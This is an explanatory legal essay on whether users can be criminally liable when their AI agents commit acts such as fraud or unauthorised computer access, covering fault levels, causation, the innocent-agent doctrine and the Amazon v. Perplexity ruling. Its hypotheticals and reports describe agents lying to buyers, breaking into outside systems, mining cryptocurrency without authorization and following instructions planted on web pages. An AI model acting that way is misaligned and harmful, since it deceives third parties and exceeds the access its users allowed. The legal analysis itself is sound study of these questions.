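# Criminal intent and recklessness when a user's AI agent commits the harmful act

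## How a crime is defined and where an AI agent fits

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as browsing, sending messages, making payments and running code, with little step-by-step instruction. Its user is the person who gives it a task and access to accounts, money or tools. Sometimes an agent given a lawful task does something that would be a crime if a human did it, such as lying to a customer or entering a computer system without permission. Courts cannot convict the software, and they can convict the user only on proof of the user's own conduct and, for most crimes, the user's own fault. A user who typed one lawful instruction may have done very little and barely thought about it.

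The law on this point is old, and courts and legislatures in the United States and England made it for people who act alone, through other people, or with machines that operate roughly as directed. American criminal law varies by state, but many states follow the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. New Hampshire did so in nearly the same words, as the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* shows. England has no equivalent code and relies on separate statutes and decided cases.

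### What a prosecutor must prove

Most crimes have a conduct element (*actus reus*) and a fault element (*mens rea*). The conduct element is an act or a failure to act, in certain circumstances and sometimes with a certain result. The fault element is the state of mind, or the failure of care, that the offense requires. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for American practitioners, treats both as essential in most cases. The prosecutor has to prove them beyond reasonable doubt, which English judges explain to juries as being sure.

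Section 1.13 of the Model Penal Code divides the outward part of a crime into conduct, attendant circumstances and results. In the crime of handling stolen goods, receiving the goods is the conduct, and the fact that they are stolen is an attendant circumstance. Under section 2.01, a person can be guilty only on the basis of conduct that includes a voluntary act, or the omission of an act that the person was physically able to perform. An omission alone is enough only where the offense expressly covers it or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. The Code defines an "act" as a bodily movement. The user of an AI agent makes few relevant movements: typing the task, clicking to grant access and perhaps clicking "approve".

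According to Pearson's *Elements of a crime*, an English textbook chapter, conduct and fault must also usually exist at the same time. *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024), the manual English judges use to draft jury directions, advises making clear to the jury that the prosecution must prove the defendant had the required knowledge at the time of the alleged offense. This rule is easy to apply when a person hits someone, but harder when a user types an instruction on Monday, the agent sends a false message on Wednesday and the user reads it on Thursday. If the Monday instruction is the user's only act, what the user learned on Thursday came too late to coincide with it. To rely on that knowledge, the prosecutor would need a later act by the user, such as a new approval, or a legal duty to step in.

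Some offenses (result crimes) also require that the defendant caused a particular consequence. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of causing death by careless driving. A prosecutor must first show that the consequence would not have occurred but for the defendant's conduct, and then that it was a reasonably foreseeable result. The defendant may reply that something unconnected intervened and broke the chain of causation. The Law Commission expects AI to complicate both stages. When nobody can explain why a system produced a given output, the link to a particular person's conduct may be hard to prove, and a defendant might argue that the unpredicted output was itself the intervening cause. For a user, as opposed to a developer far up the supply chain, foreseeability is harder to establish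 than the first stage, which often looks easy because the agent would not have been running without the user's instruction.

### Four levels of fault

The Model Penal Code replaces the many old terms for a guilty mind, such as "malice" and "wilfulness", with four levels, ranked from most to least blameworthy. English law has no single official list, but it has a close equivalent for each level.

| Level | *Model Penal Code*, section 2.02 | Nearest English term |
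|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The conduct or result is the person's conscious object, and the person knows, believes or hopes that the relevant circumstances exist. | Intention, in the sense of aim or purpose |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the nature of the conduct and of the circumstances, and is practically certain that the result will follow. | Knowledge, for circumstances; for results, foresight of a virtual certainty, from which a jury may find intention |
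| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do. | Recklessness: foreseeing a risk and unreasonably running it |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and failing to perceive it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. | Negligence, or gross negligence for certain serious crimes |

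The English tests for intention and recklessness come from two House of Lords cases, *Woollin* and *G*, and do not exactly match the American ones. In a brief textbook summary from Oxford University Press, the English recklessness test contains neither the word "substantial" nor the phrase "gross deviation", so on its face a smaller risk could be enough.

In *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case, Justice Elena Kagan used two drivers to distinguish purpose from knowledge. The first acts with purpose because he steers straight at a neighbor he hates, wanting to hit him. The second is fleeing a crime when he sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going. He acts with knowledge because he knows he will hurt the pedestrian, although he would have preferred a clear road. A reckless driver is aware only of a risk of hitting someone, while a negligent driver has not noticed the risk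 but should have.

The level of fault a prosecutor must prove depends on the offense. If a statute names no level, section 2.02(3) of the Code requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, so negligence is not enough. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh described recklessness as the Code's default minimum. But Congress never adopted the Code for federal crimes, and Just Security's guide reports that most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted "knowingly", meaning with awareness of the facts that made the conduct criminal. A user who saw a risk but did not know what the agent was doing might therefore be guilty under one statute and not under another that covers much the same harm. Some offenses impose strict liability, meaning they require no fault for one or more elements.

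The level of fault required can also differ between elements of the same offense. Maddison and colleagues give judges the example of a person who throws a glass during a disturbance in a pub and injures someone. To convict the defendant of assault occasioning actual bodily harm, the jury must be sure that he threw the glass, that he either intended it to hit someone or was aware that it might and unreasonably took that risk, and that it caused an injury, however slight. But the prosecutor does not have to prove that he intended or foresaw any injury.

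Asking whether the user had a guilty mind is usually too broad. A user can intend one element of an offense, such as making money, but be only reckless or even ignorant about another, such as whether what the agent tells people is true.

### Between the instruction and the result

An agent works in a loop. The software around the AI model gives it the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model generates a next step, such as a web search or a message to somebody. The software carries out that step and adds the outcome to the record. This repeats until the task is complete or something stops the run. In the Law Commission's example, a user gives an agent a single instruction to plan and book a holiday. The agent works out that it needs a destination, a place to stay and transport within a budget, then makes the bookings through a web browser. The user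 doesn't have to dictate the steps, which is the appeal of an agent in most uses, but this also means that the user may never have seen or chosen the step that does the harm.

An agent can receive instructions from several sources besides the user. The developer (the company that builds the model or the agent product) adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that runs in the background of each task and can restrict what the agent will do. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, therefore describes the agent as working under nested instructions from two or more parties. Web pages and messages from strangers also enter the record as the agent works, and some may contain instructions meant to divert it.

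Still, the user makes choices, beginning with the task, and a narrower task would leave fewer decisions to the software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms are acceptable, which methods are off limits, or whether the agent should ask for consent along the way.

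Permissions limit what an agent can use. Krook points out, for example, that an agent needs the user's card details or login credentials before it can hire people through an online labor platform. The user may also decide which actions need approval. An agent might draft messages freely but stop before sending one, or it might send everything and stop only before spending money. Finally, a person may review what the agent has done, either during the run or afterward. The Law Commission describes a wide range of review. At one end, a medical professional checks an AI system's reading of a scan before the patient receives any diagnosis. At the other, a customer-service chatbot answers with minimal human oversight, except when a question or complaint is passed to a person.

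These choices matter to a criminal court because each is something the user did, or declined to do, at a particular moment, often with an electronic record. An approval on Wednesday is a new voluntary act, and by then the user may know things that nobody could have known on Monday. A decision not to read the messages is harder to classify. It might be evidence of a guilty mind, a breach of some duty, or ordinary use of software bought to save time.

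### Why the agent is not a defendant

Under current law, prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent with a crime. The Law Commission explains that nobody can sue or prosecute AI systems because they have no legal personality, the status that lets an entity hold rights and owe duties in its own name. The Model Penal Code also excludes them, because it defines a "person" as a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. Krook adds that the law treats AI as software or property, with no capacity to act in the legal sense and no mind that could be guilty.

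An AI agent can't be charged with a crime because it isn't a legal person, not because it is made of code. Companies have no minds either, but they are legal persons, and prosecutors regularly charge them. An English court will generally convict a company only by attributing to it the acts and state of mind of a human being, unless a statute provides another route. A legislature could create a comparable status for AI agents; the Law Commission notes that the law has given a form of personality to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. The Commission discusses the idea for AI without recommending it, and doubts that any present system is advanced enough to warrant it.

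A prosecutor therefore has to find every element of the offense in some human or company. The Law Commission is explicit that what matters is what the relevant person knew, whatever information the system held, so the user does not count as knowing something merely because it is in the agent's record. Where no person has the required fault, there may be no crime at all, which writers on the subject call a liability gap or responsibility gap. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and negligence does not require even that, so a user can meet either standard without being able to predict what an agent will do. Krook sets out a strong version of the gap argument, on which users cannot be responsible because they cannot predict the agent's actions. This goes too far as a statement of criminal law, and Krook himself goes on to argue for holding users liable through intent, recklessness or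 strict liability. The Law Commission adds that a gap is not automatically a defect, since plenty of harm that humans do to one another is not criminal either.

### The phone sale

Suppose a user has 200 used phones and on Monday tells an AI agent to sell them all by Friday. The agent has the login to the user's account on an online marketplace and a stock list that records the batteries as worn. It can message buyers and agree on prices without the user's approval. When buyers ask about the batteries, the agent tells them that the batteries are new, and the phones sell. The user wrote the stock list and knows that the batteries are worn.

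If a human seller sent those messages, the natural English charge would be fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*. The seller must dishonestly make a false representation, intending to use it to gain something or to expose someone else to loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it "is, or might be" so. The offense therefore requires dishonesty, knowledge and intention, each directed at something different. It is complete even if no buyer loses money, so it is not a result crime. In the United States, the obvious federal charge would be wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud.

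Not every sales claim is a matter for the criminal courts. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Fraud Act 2006*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that buyers are expected to take some care to protect themselves, and that civil proceedings or advertising regulation may be more suitable than prosecution. "Great phone, lasts for ages" would probably not be a criminal matter. A claim that the battery is new is different because it states a plain fact about the goods, and a buyer will pay more for a new battery.

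The Law Commission considers a similar case, with a company in place of the user. The company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors, and nobody reads the messages before they go out. The system learns that false statements are more likely to persuade investors and begins to make them about the company's products. The relevant offense, under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, covers false statements made knowingly or recklessly. The Commission thinks that either knowledge or recklessness might be difficult to prove, because the company knew that the system was making statements but was not aware of any particular one, and it may have had reason to think the risk of falsehood was very low. The Commission reaches that view only after assuming that the company "made" the statements.

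The Commission's company is a blank as far as its thoughts go, and for a criminal court the thoughts are most of the case. In the phone sale the instruction, the permissions and the agent's messages can stay exactly the same while the user's state of mind varies:

1. The user wanted buyers to hear that the batteries were new, although the instruction did not mention batteries.
2. The user had seen some of the agent's earlier messages, suspected from them that it was lying about the batteries, and did not look at the rest.
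3. The user had no suspicion about this particular sale, but knew that agents of this kind sometimes lie to get a task done, and let it run.
4. The user never considered that the agent might say anything untrue.

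## Whether the agent's act counts as the user's act

Before a court compares what the four phone sellers were thinking, it has to decide whether they told buyers that the batteries were new or only started a program that did. The answer is the same for all four, because they gave the same instruction and their buyers read the same false messages. The Law Commission assumed that the program's act counted as the act of the company it discussed. The *Fraud Act 2006* does not resolve the question. Section 2(5) covers lies that a person submits to a machine, such as a payment terminal, but no provision deals with statements that a machine composes for a person.

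### The tool argument

The argument for treating the messages as the user's own is that an AI agent is a tool, and someone who uses a tool to do something has done it themselves. On this view, the user did whatever the agent did with the user's account. People accept this reasoning for ordinary software. For example, a person who schedules a threatening email for midnight has sent a threat, even if they are asleep when it goes out.

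Krook rejects the first premise. He thinks "tool" may have suited earlier generative AI, but that an agent is an actor because it plans, communicates, calls on other software and acts on the user's behalf. That describes agents fairly, but it doesn't change their legal class. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also think that autonomy strains the law, but they accept that the law still treats AI as property. Existing tools can also choose the means. A satellite navigation system picks the route, and nobody doubts that the driver drove there. But it can choose only among roads, whereas an agent with a browser and a login can find fraudulent ways to sell phones.

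The first premise therefore holds, but only because "tool" here means little more than "not a person". The second premise is weaker. A person who uses a tool does what they set it to do, but not obviously everything that happens while it is running. Dogs, for example, are also property, and they choose their own means. An owner who sets a dog on a neighbor has attacked the neighbor, but an owner whose dog slips through a gate and bites the neighbor has not. In the second case, a prosecutor in England would use the separate offense for owners whose dogs are dangerously out of control, under section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991.

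The phone seller's agent falls somewhere between those two dogs. The user wanted it to write to buyers from the user's account about the user's goods, and answering questions about batteries was part of the job. The agent added only the lie. A court would probably treat such messages as the user's act, so guilt would depend on the fault element. That treatment gets harder to defend as the agent strays from the job. If the agent broke into a rival seller's account and deleted the competing listings, it would be harder to say that the user did this with a tool, because the user never set out to do it.

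### Whether an unforeseen choice breaks the chain

Where the offense requires a result, the user can also argue that the agent's choice broke the chain of causation between the instruction and the harm. A human choice can do this. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. Because the second man was an adult who knew what he was doing, the injection was his own act, even though the danger was easy to foresee.

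The rule that another person's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation does not fit an agent's choice, because the rule rests on the idea that informed adults are responsible for what they decide to do. Nobody holds software responsible for anything, so the blame cannot pass to the agent. An unforeseen step by software is closer to a storm or a bolting horse, which can break the chain only when it is a freak event.

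Under section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, causation depends, roughly, on whether the result was too remote or accidental to bear on the defendant's liability. The kind of harm matters more under that test than how it came about. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear space on a shared server, and it deletes another firm's records. The agent's particular commands may surprise the user, but lost records are hardly a remote or accidental result of deleting files. For crimes of recklessness, causation under the same section depends on whether the result fell within the risk the defendant was aware of, so it becomes largely a question of fault.

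An AI agent can, however, bring a free human being into the chain of causation, as Krook's agents do when they hire people through online labor platforms. If a hired worker understands that the job is a crime and does it anyway, a user who knew nothing of it has a real argument under *Kennedy* that the worker's choice broke the chain. If the agent deceived the worker, that argument fails because the choice was not informed.

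Fraud by false representation requires no result, so a user charged with it has no use for the argument that the chain of causation was broken. The user has to argue instead that the act was not theirs. In August 2026 an American appeals court decided such a dispute, over who had entered a computer.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon.com when the user asks. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) recounts that Perplexity launched the Assistant anyway and chose not to send a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it.

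Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. The CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney thought the question was close but granted a preliminary injunction, an order to keep the Assistant out of the store while the case continued. On August 4 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside.

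The path of the communications mattered most. In the court's account, as reported by the law firm WSGR, the browser on the user's machine fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant analyzes the screen and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for the next operation on the page but never contact Amazon's servers. Perplexity argued that it had therefore never entered Amazon's computers, and that any intent to enter the password-protected parts of the site belonged to the user. Amazon replied that servers directing the Assistant inside those parts were not passive.

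The panel concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. At the hearing, according to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung had offered a description that would have favored Amazon, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in, but the panel did not adopt it. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, followed *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, in defining "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel read that word as referring to a person. In a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the opinion describes the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it "currently" is. The California claim was likely to fail for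 the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly and also covers causing access.

The definition of "whoever" that the panel cited, which comes from the federal firearms laws, excludes the Assistant but includes corporations, so it still leaves both the user and Perplexity as candidates. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), accepts that a person does the accessing and thinks the hard part is working out which person.

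Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) treats the product's design as decisive because Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's. The panel used the same fact to address earlier cases. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable when its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook, but the court had mostly discussed authorization and assumed access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a district court had found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but Perplexity's servers still had no direct contact with Amazon's.

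The panel also supported its reading with the rule of lenity, which resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applied in this civil suit because the CFAA's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The judges thought Amazon's reading was far from the statute's purpose of stopping hacking. They also worried that it could make ordinary users criminally liable for facilitating Perplexity's alleged intrusion, and doubted that Congress had wanted that.

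The panel limited its ruling to access under the two hacking statutes, on the record before it, and left tort claims open. In a footnote, it added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the panel was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it judged only Amazon's likelihood of success, and that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts the website's servers directly. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

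### Access without guilt

The ruling helps Perplexity by treating the access as the user's. Eric Goldman, a law professor who hosts and comments on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. That possibility is in some tension with the panel's aim, since it wanted to spare users criminal exposure as Perplexity's helpers and did so by holding that users themselves had gained access.

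Access is only one element, and the CFAA also requires that it be intentional and unauthorized. A Comet user who sends the Assistant to Amazon plainly means to enter Amazon, usually through an account that Amazon provided. The user had asked for the act in dispute, so the panel did not need to consider an agent that goes somewhere its user never had in mind.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the agent guesses a password and searches an airline's staff booking system. If the agent works through a browser on the user's machine, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the user entered the system, but it does not make the entry intentional.

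It also produces an odd result when the browser runs on the developer's servers instead. The user's computer never connects to the airline's, so the developer may be the one who gained access, even though the user typed the same instruction with the same state of mind. Network routing is a poor test of who has committed a crime, though it may be a workable way to decide which company a civil court can restrain. A criminal court would also have to consider whether the user had caused the crime through another.

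A similar problem arises in copyright law. In *Cablevision*, a case Goldman teaches, a company stored television recordings for its customers, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Unlike Cablevision's customers, who chose which programs to record, this user chose no work to copy and may not have expected any copying. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that such a general request is too remote from the copying to make the user directly liable.

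Even when it is clear who was running the software, fault is a separate question. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their own security tests had broken into outside systems. Masnick reports in Techdirt a general view that CFAA charges are unlikely, partly because the statute requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. He contrasts this with the case of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers. Morris did not choose each machine or mean to disable so many, but he built the worm to enter other people's computers, and a jury convicted him.

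In the phone sale, too, attributing the messages to the user gives a court no way to tell the four sellers apart.

### The responsibility gap

On a rival view, the agent's autonomy breaks the link between the user and the act. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. In Krook's summary, Matthias argues that manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but may be unable to foresee or control what an autonomous machine does. He concludes that society must either ban such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

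Krook gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hires people online to form a company and hold meetings, and generates a fringe religion to inspire the followers. The user is shocked to discover what it has done. According to Krook, the user only prompted the agent and intended no crime, and the developer only built it and did not foresee such a scheme. The agent cannot be guilty, and the hired workers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of. Across five such scenarios, Krook counts 20 possible outcomes for individual participants. In one, the participant is clearly liable. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. In the other nine, the participant is not liable, although someone else in the same scenario may be.

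The count depends on how Krook drew up the scenarios, but the example is a good one because "make me lots of money" is close to what people really ask for. In it, the user did not perform the conduct element, because the agent did, and also lacked the required state of mind. Krook's result depends on the missing state of mind. If the user had typed the same words hoping for a pyramid scheme, few people would want the agent's autonomy to save that user from liability. Krook himself holds a user liable who deliberately has an agent commit a crime, though the agent plans and acts just as independently, so autonomy alone does not break the link between the user and the agent's act.

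An agent's autonomy makes a culpable state of mind harder to find and to prove. Krook calls one form of this the "many hands" problem, in which so many people and agents contribute that no single decision looks like the crime. Mukherjee and Chang warn of the opposite error, in which blame falls on the nearest human regardless of how much that person controlled. They cite a Tesla driver who had Autopilot engaged and in 2023 pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. That case gives limited help to prosecutors of AI users, because a driver sits at the wheel and has duties of their own, while an agent's user may be asleep when it acts.

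### Tracing fault through the chain of actors

Mukherjee and Chang address the gap by using the agent's behavior as evidence about the people behind it, without making the agent a legal person. After harm has occurred, their method, Operational Agency, uses the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then place these features on a causal graph linking developers, those who later adapted the model, the businesses that deployed it, and users, to determine what each contributed.

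In the phone sale, such a graph might show that the sales target came from the user, that the developer's standing instructions didn't cover honesty, and that the user had given the agent an accurate stock list but no approval step. The last detail is especially useful because the lack of an approval step is usually somebody's choice.

The substitutes for intent and foresight cause more problems in a criminal court. The record may show that the agent predicted better sales if buyers believed the batteries were new. This is evidence of how the software worked, but it is evidence of what the user foresaw only if the user read the record or already knew that agents behave this way. Mukherjee and Chang test the method on cases in tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, and speak of apportioning culpability. A civil court can assign 70% of the fault to a developer and 30% to a user,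 but a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and a jury cannot find that a defendant had a fraction of the required intent.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars one version of the autonomy argument. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore applies to users as well as companies.

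The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025. The bill sets no starting date and has no urgency clause. GovBuddy's *AB 316* explains that most such California bills take effect the following January 1. The law firm Baker Botts accordingly gives the effective date as January 1, 2026.

A defendant whose agent did harm cannot simply argue that "the AI did it on its own", but may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of others. For example, the defendant may argue that nobody could reasonably have expected the harm.

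The law does not apply to prosecutions. The bill's stated subject is civil actions, and it refers to harm to "the plaintiff", whereas in a criminal case the state brings the charge, whoever was harmed. A phone seller sued by a disappointed buyer in California may not use the agent's independence as an excuse for the lie, but if charged with fraud over the same messages, the seller may cite that independence to cast doubt on any intent to deceive, which the prosecutor has to prove.

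## The innocent-agent doctrine

Under the innocent-agent doctrine, which long predates software, a court treats an innocent person's act as the act of whoever used that person to commit a crime. Suppose a poisoner gives a servant a bottle of poison labeled as medicine to take to a patient, and the patient dies. The servant, who believed the label, has committed no crime, but the court can convict the poisoner of murder. If a court decided that an AI agent was too independent to be its user's tool, a prosecutor would probably turn to this doctrine next.

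### What the doctrine requires

The doctrine has three conditions: the defendant causes another to carry out some or all of the offense's conduct element; the other is not guilty of the offense, usually because of ignorance, childhood or insanity; and the defendant has the fault that the offense requires. A 1972 English Law Commission definition, quoted by the High Court of Australia in *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), requires the defendant to cause the conduct "intentionally".

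An eighteenth-century writer called the innocent-agent doctrine a "rule of necessity". At common law, an accessory could ordinarily be guilty only if somebody else was guilty as the principal, the person who commits the crime. A poisoner who used an unwitting servant would therefore have escaped liability, because the servant was not guilty of murder. The courts avoided this result by treating the poisoner as the principal.

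The word "agent" is confusing here because in private law it means someone with authority to make contracts and other legal arrangements for another person. Two of the judges in *Pinkstone* preferred the term "innocent instrument". An airline that unknowingly carries a box of drugs is an innocent agent in the criminal sense, although it has no authority to bind the sender to anything. The difference matters for AI agents because the criminal doctrine depends on what the user intended to bring about, not on how much authority the user handed over. A user may therefore delegate a great deal to an AI agent without becoming criminally responsible for everything it does.

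The English scholar Glanville Williams, whom the High Court of Australia also cites, described a person used as an innocent agent as "a mere machine whose movements are regulated by the offender". The doctrine is needed when a person stands between the defendant and the harm, because the law normally treats that person's act as their own. With an actual machine there may be nobody in between, and the court can then find that the user committed the act without a special doctrine. Either way, the court must also find that the user was at fault.

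### Two American wordings

The *Model Penal Code* states the doctrine in section 2.06(2)(a). A person is accountable for another's conduct if, "acting with the kind of culpability that is sufficient" for the offense, they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in that conduct. Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes* shows that New Jersey enacted the rule in those words.

An AI agent is not an innocent person under the Code, because the Code's definition of "person" leaves out software. That definition does not apply where a different meaning "plainly is required", but a court that resolves doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor is unlikely to find that "person" plainly has to include software. The user can still be guilty, because Section 2.06(1) also makes people guilty of what they do by their own conduct. A prosecutor in a Model Penal Code state would therefore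 have to argue that using the agent was the user's own conduct.

The federal statute does not have this difficulty. Section 2(b) of title 18 punishes as a principal "whoever willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offense if the defendant or another person performed it directly (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Principals*, 2011). This wording requires only a person who causes the act. The word "whoever", which excluded the Assistant in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, here refers to the user, and the software can be the means by which the act is done. The notes to the 1948 revision of the federal code support this reading, since they refer to crimes committed through an innocent agent "or instrumentality".

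Congress added the word "willfully" to section 2(b) in 1951. In *United States v. Gabriel* (1997), the federal appeals court in New York read the section to require that the defendant intentionally cause the act and have whatever mental state the underlying offense demands. So section 2(b) fits a machine better than the Code does, but it does not reach a user who asked for a cheap flight to Lisbon and whose agent broke into an airline's systems. That user caused the break-in, since it would not have happened without the request, but did not cause it willfully.

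### Poison by an unplanned route

In 1840 an English court tried Catherine Michael for the murder of her nine-month-old son. According to LexPlug, which misnames the case *People v. Acosta*, she gave the baby's nurse about an ounce of laudanum, an opium preparation, and told her to give him a teaspoonful every night. Michael said it was medicine but meant it to kill him. The nurse thought the baby needed no medicine and put the bottle on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old boy later found it. He gave some to the baby, who died.

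Michael argued that the boy had caused the death. Her plan had failed because the person she chose to carry it out had declined to act, and she had never dealt with the boy about the bottle. The jury convicted her anyway. The trial court referred the question to the judges, who upheld the verdict and treated the boy's act as legally hers. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, they held that she had caused her son's death.

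For AI agents, the case suggests that a user who wants a crime committed does not escape liability just because the software commits it in a way the user did not plan. Suppose a user wants buyers deceived in private messages, but the agent puts the lie in the public listing or passes the job to a second agent that tells it. Every buyer still reads what the user wanted them to read. A court following *Michael* would be unlikely to accept the argument that the user had expected a different method. The Model Penal Code leads to much the same result. A treatise on vLex explains that when events diverge from the plan, the Code treats the divergence as a question about the defendant's culpability, not about causation in the older sense.

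*Michael* has a weakness as a precedent, though, because the court could have convicted the defendant without calling the boy her instrument. Murder requires only that the defendant cause a death with the necessary intent, and she did that by sending a bottle of poison into a house with a baby in it. "Instrument" is also an odd word for a child she did not know would be involved. Fraud by false representation, by contrast, requires somebody to make a representation, and it is less clear that a defendant "makes" a statement when it reaches the victim by a route the defendant neither chose nor expected.

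In *Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s, a husband who meant to kill his wife gave her a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Krook uses the case to show that the wife was innocent and the husband guilty of murder. His intention to kill his wife was enough to make him guilty of murdering the child. By the same reasoning, it would be no defence for a fraudulent user that the agent had deceived the wrong buyer.

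A user may therefore be guilty even if the harm came about by an unplanned route or fell on an unplanned victim. The result is different if the user did not plan a crime at all. If Catherine Michael had honestly believed that the bottle held medicine, she would not have been a murderer, even if the nurse and the boy had done exactly the same things and the victim had still died. The innocent-agent doctrine attributes the boy's act to her, but it cannot supply her with a guilty mind, because the boy did not have one. An AI agent does not have one either, so if the user also lacked one, a court has no guilty mind to find.

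Krook suggests that when a user intends one crime and the agent commits a larger one, the user's liability depends on whether they foresaw the larger crime as possible. He relies on *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), a case about accomplices whose rule the United Kingdom's Supreme Court abandoned in *R v Jogee* (2016). An English jury may now treat foresight as evidence that an accomplice intended to assist or encourage the further crime, but foresight is not a substitute for that intention. A user who sends an agent to steal a customer list is not automatically guilty of blackmail if the agent decides to threaten the customers.

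### When the instrument serves someone else

*Pinkstone* itself concerned an intermediary whose purpose differed from the defendant's. Anthony Pinkstone sent a box of methylamphetamine by air from Sydney to Perth. The airline, Ansett, knew nothing about the drugs and was his innocent agent for the flight. In Perth, police officers in borrowed Ansett uniforms took over the cargo counter and handed the box to the man who came for it. Pinkstone wanted this delivery to happen, but none of the five judges would have attributed an independent police delivery to him, although two doubted that the police had taken the box from Ansett. His conviction stood because the statute defined "supply" to include sending, and Ansett had already carried the box to Perth for him.

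An AI agent can depart from its instructions without having a purpose of its own that the law would recognize. Krook mentions an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency without authorization during training, although its task did not require it. Calling the mining "the agent's purpose" would not make anybody guilty of it. The better reason not to attribute the mining to the person who set the task is that this person never intended it.

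A stranger who plants instructions on a web page that the agent reads is a closer parallel to the police in *Pinkstone*. If the agent then sends the user's customers a fraudulent invoice, the stranger intended the fraud and the agent carried it out as the stranger's instrument, even though it was still running on the user's account and at the user's expense.

### Calling off an agent too late

A person who starts a crime through an innocent agent may try to stop it before the agent has finished. In *White v Ridley*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1978, the defendant had left a box with cannabis hidden inside with an air carrier in Singapore for delivery to Australia. He flew ahead, began to suspect he was under surveillance, and tried to stop the shipment. The carrier sent it anyway. The court upheld his conviction for importing the drug. According to the later account in *Pinkstone*,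 the majority decided against him because he had not done all that was reasonably necessary to stop the importation.

An AI agent is usually easier to stop than a box at an airport, but that does not necessarily help the user, because a court applying *White* would look at what the user could have done. Typing "please don't send those" into a chat window is a weak effort if the user could have revoked the agent's password, and weaker still if the user knew that messages were already waiting in a queue.

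Krebs (2024), in *Withdrawal from Attempts?*, explains that under English law someone who helped or encouraged another offender can escape liability by withdrawing, but a principal who has gone beyond mere preparation cannot. A person who acts through an innocent agent is a principal, so a user who launches an AI agent in order to defraud, and shuts it down before it contacts anyone, may already be guilty of an attempt. Krebs thinks the rule for principals is wrong where there is a gap between the defendant's last act and the crime, as when a poisoner snatches the bottle away just before the victim drinks. Under German law, a voluntary change of mind of that kind would exclude liability, and Krebs argues that English courts could interpret their own law the same way. Software that runs for days after a single instruction would make such gaps common.

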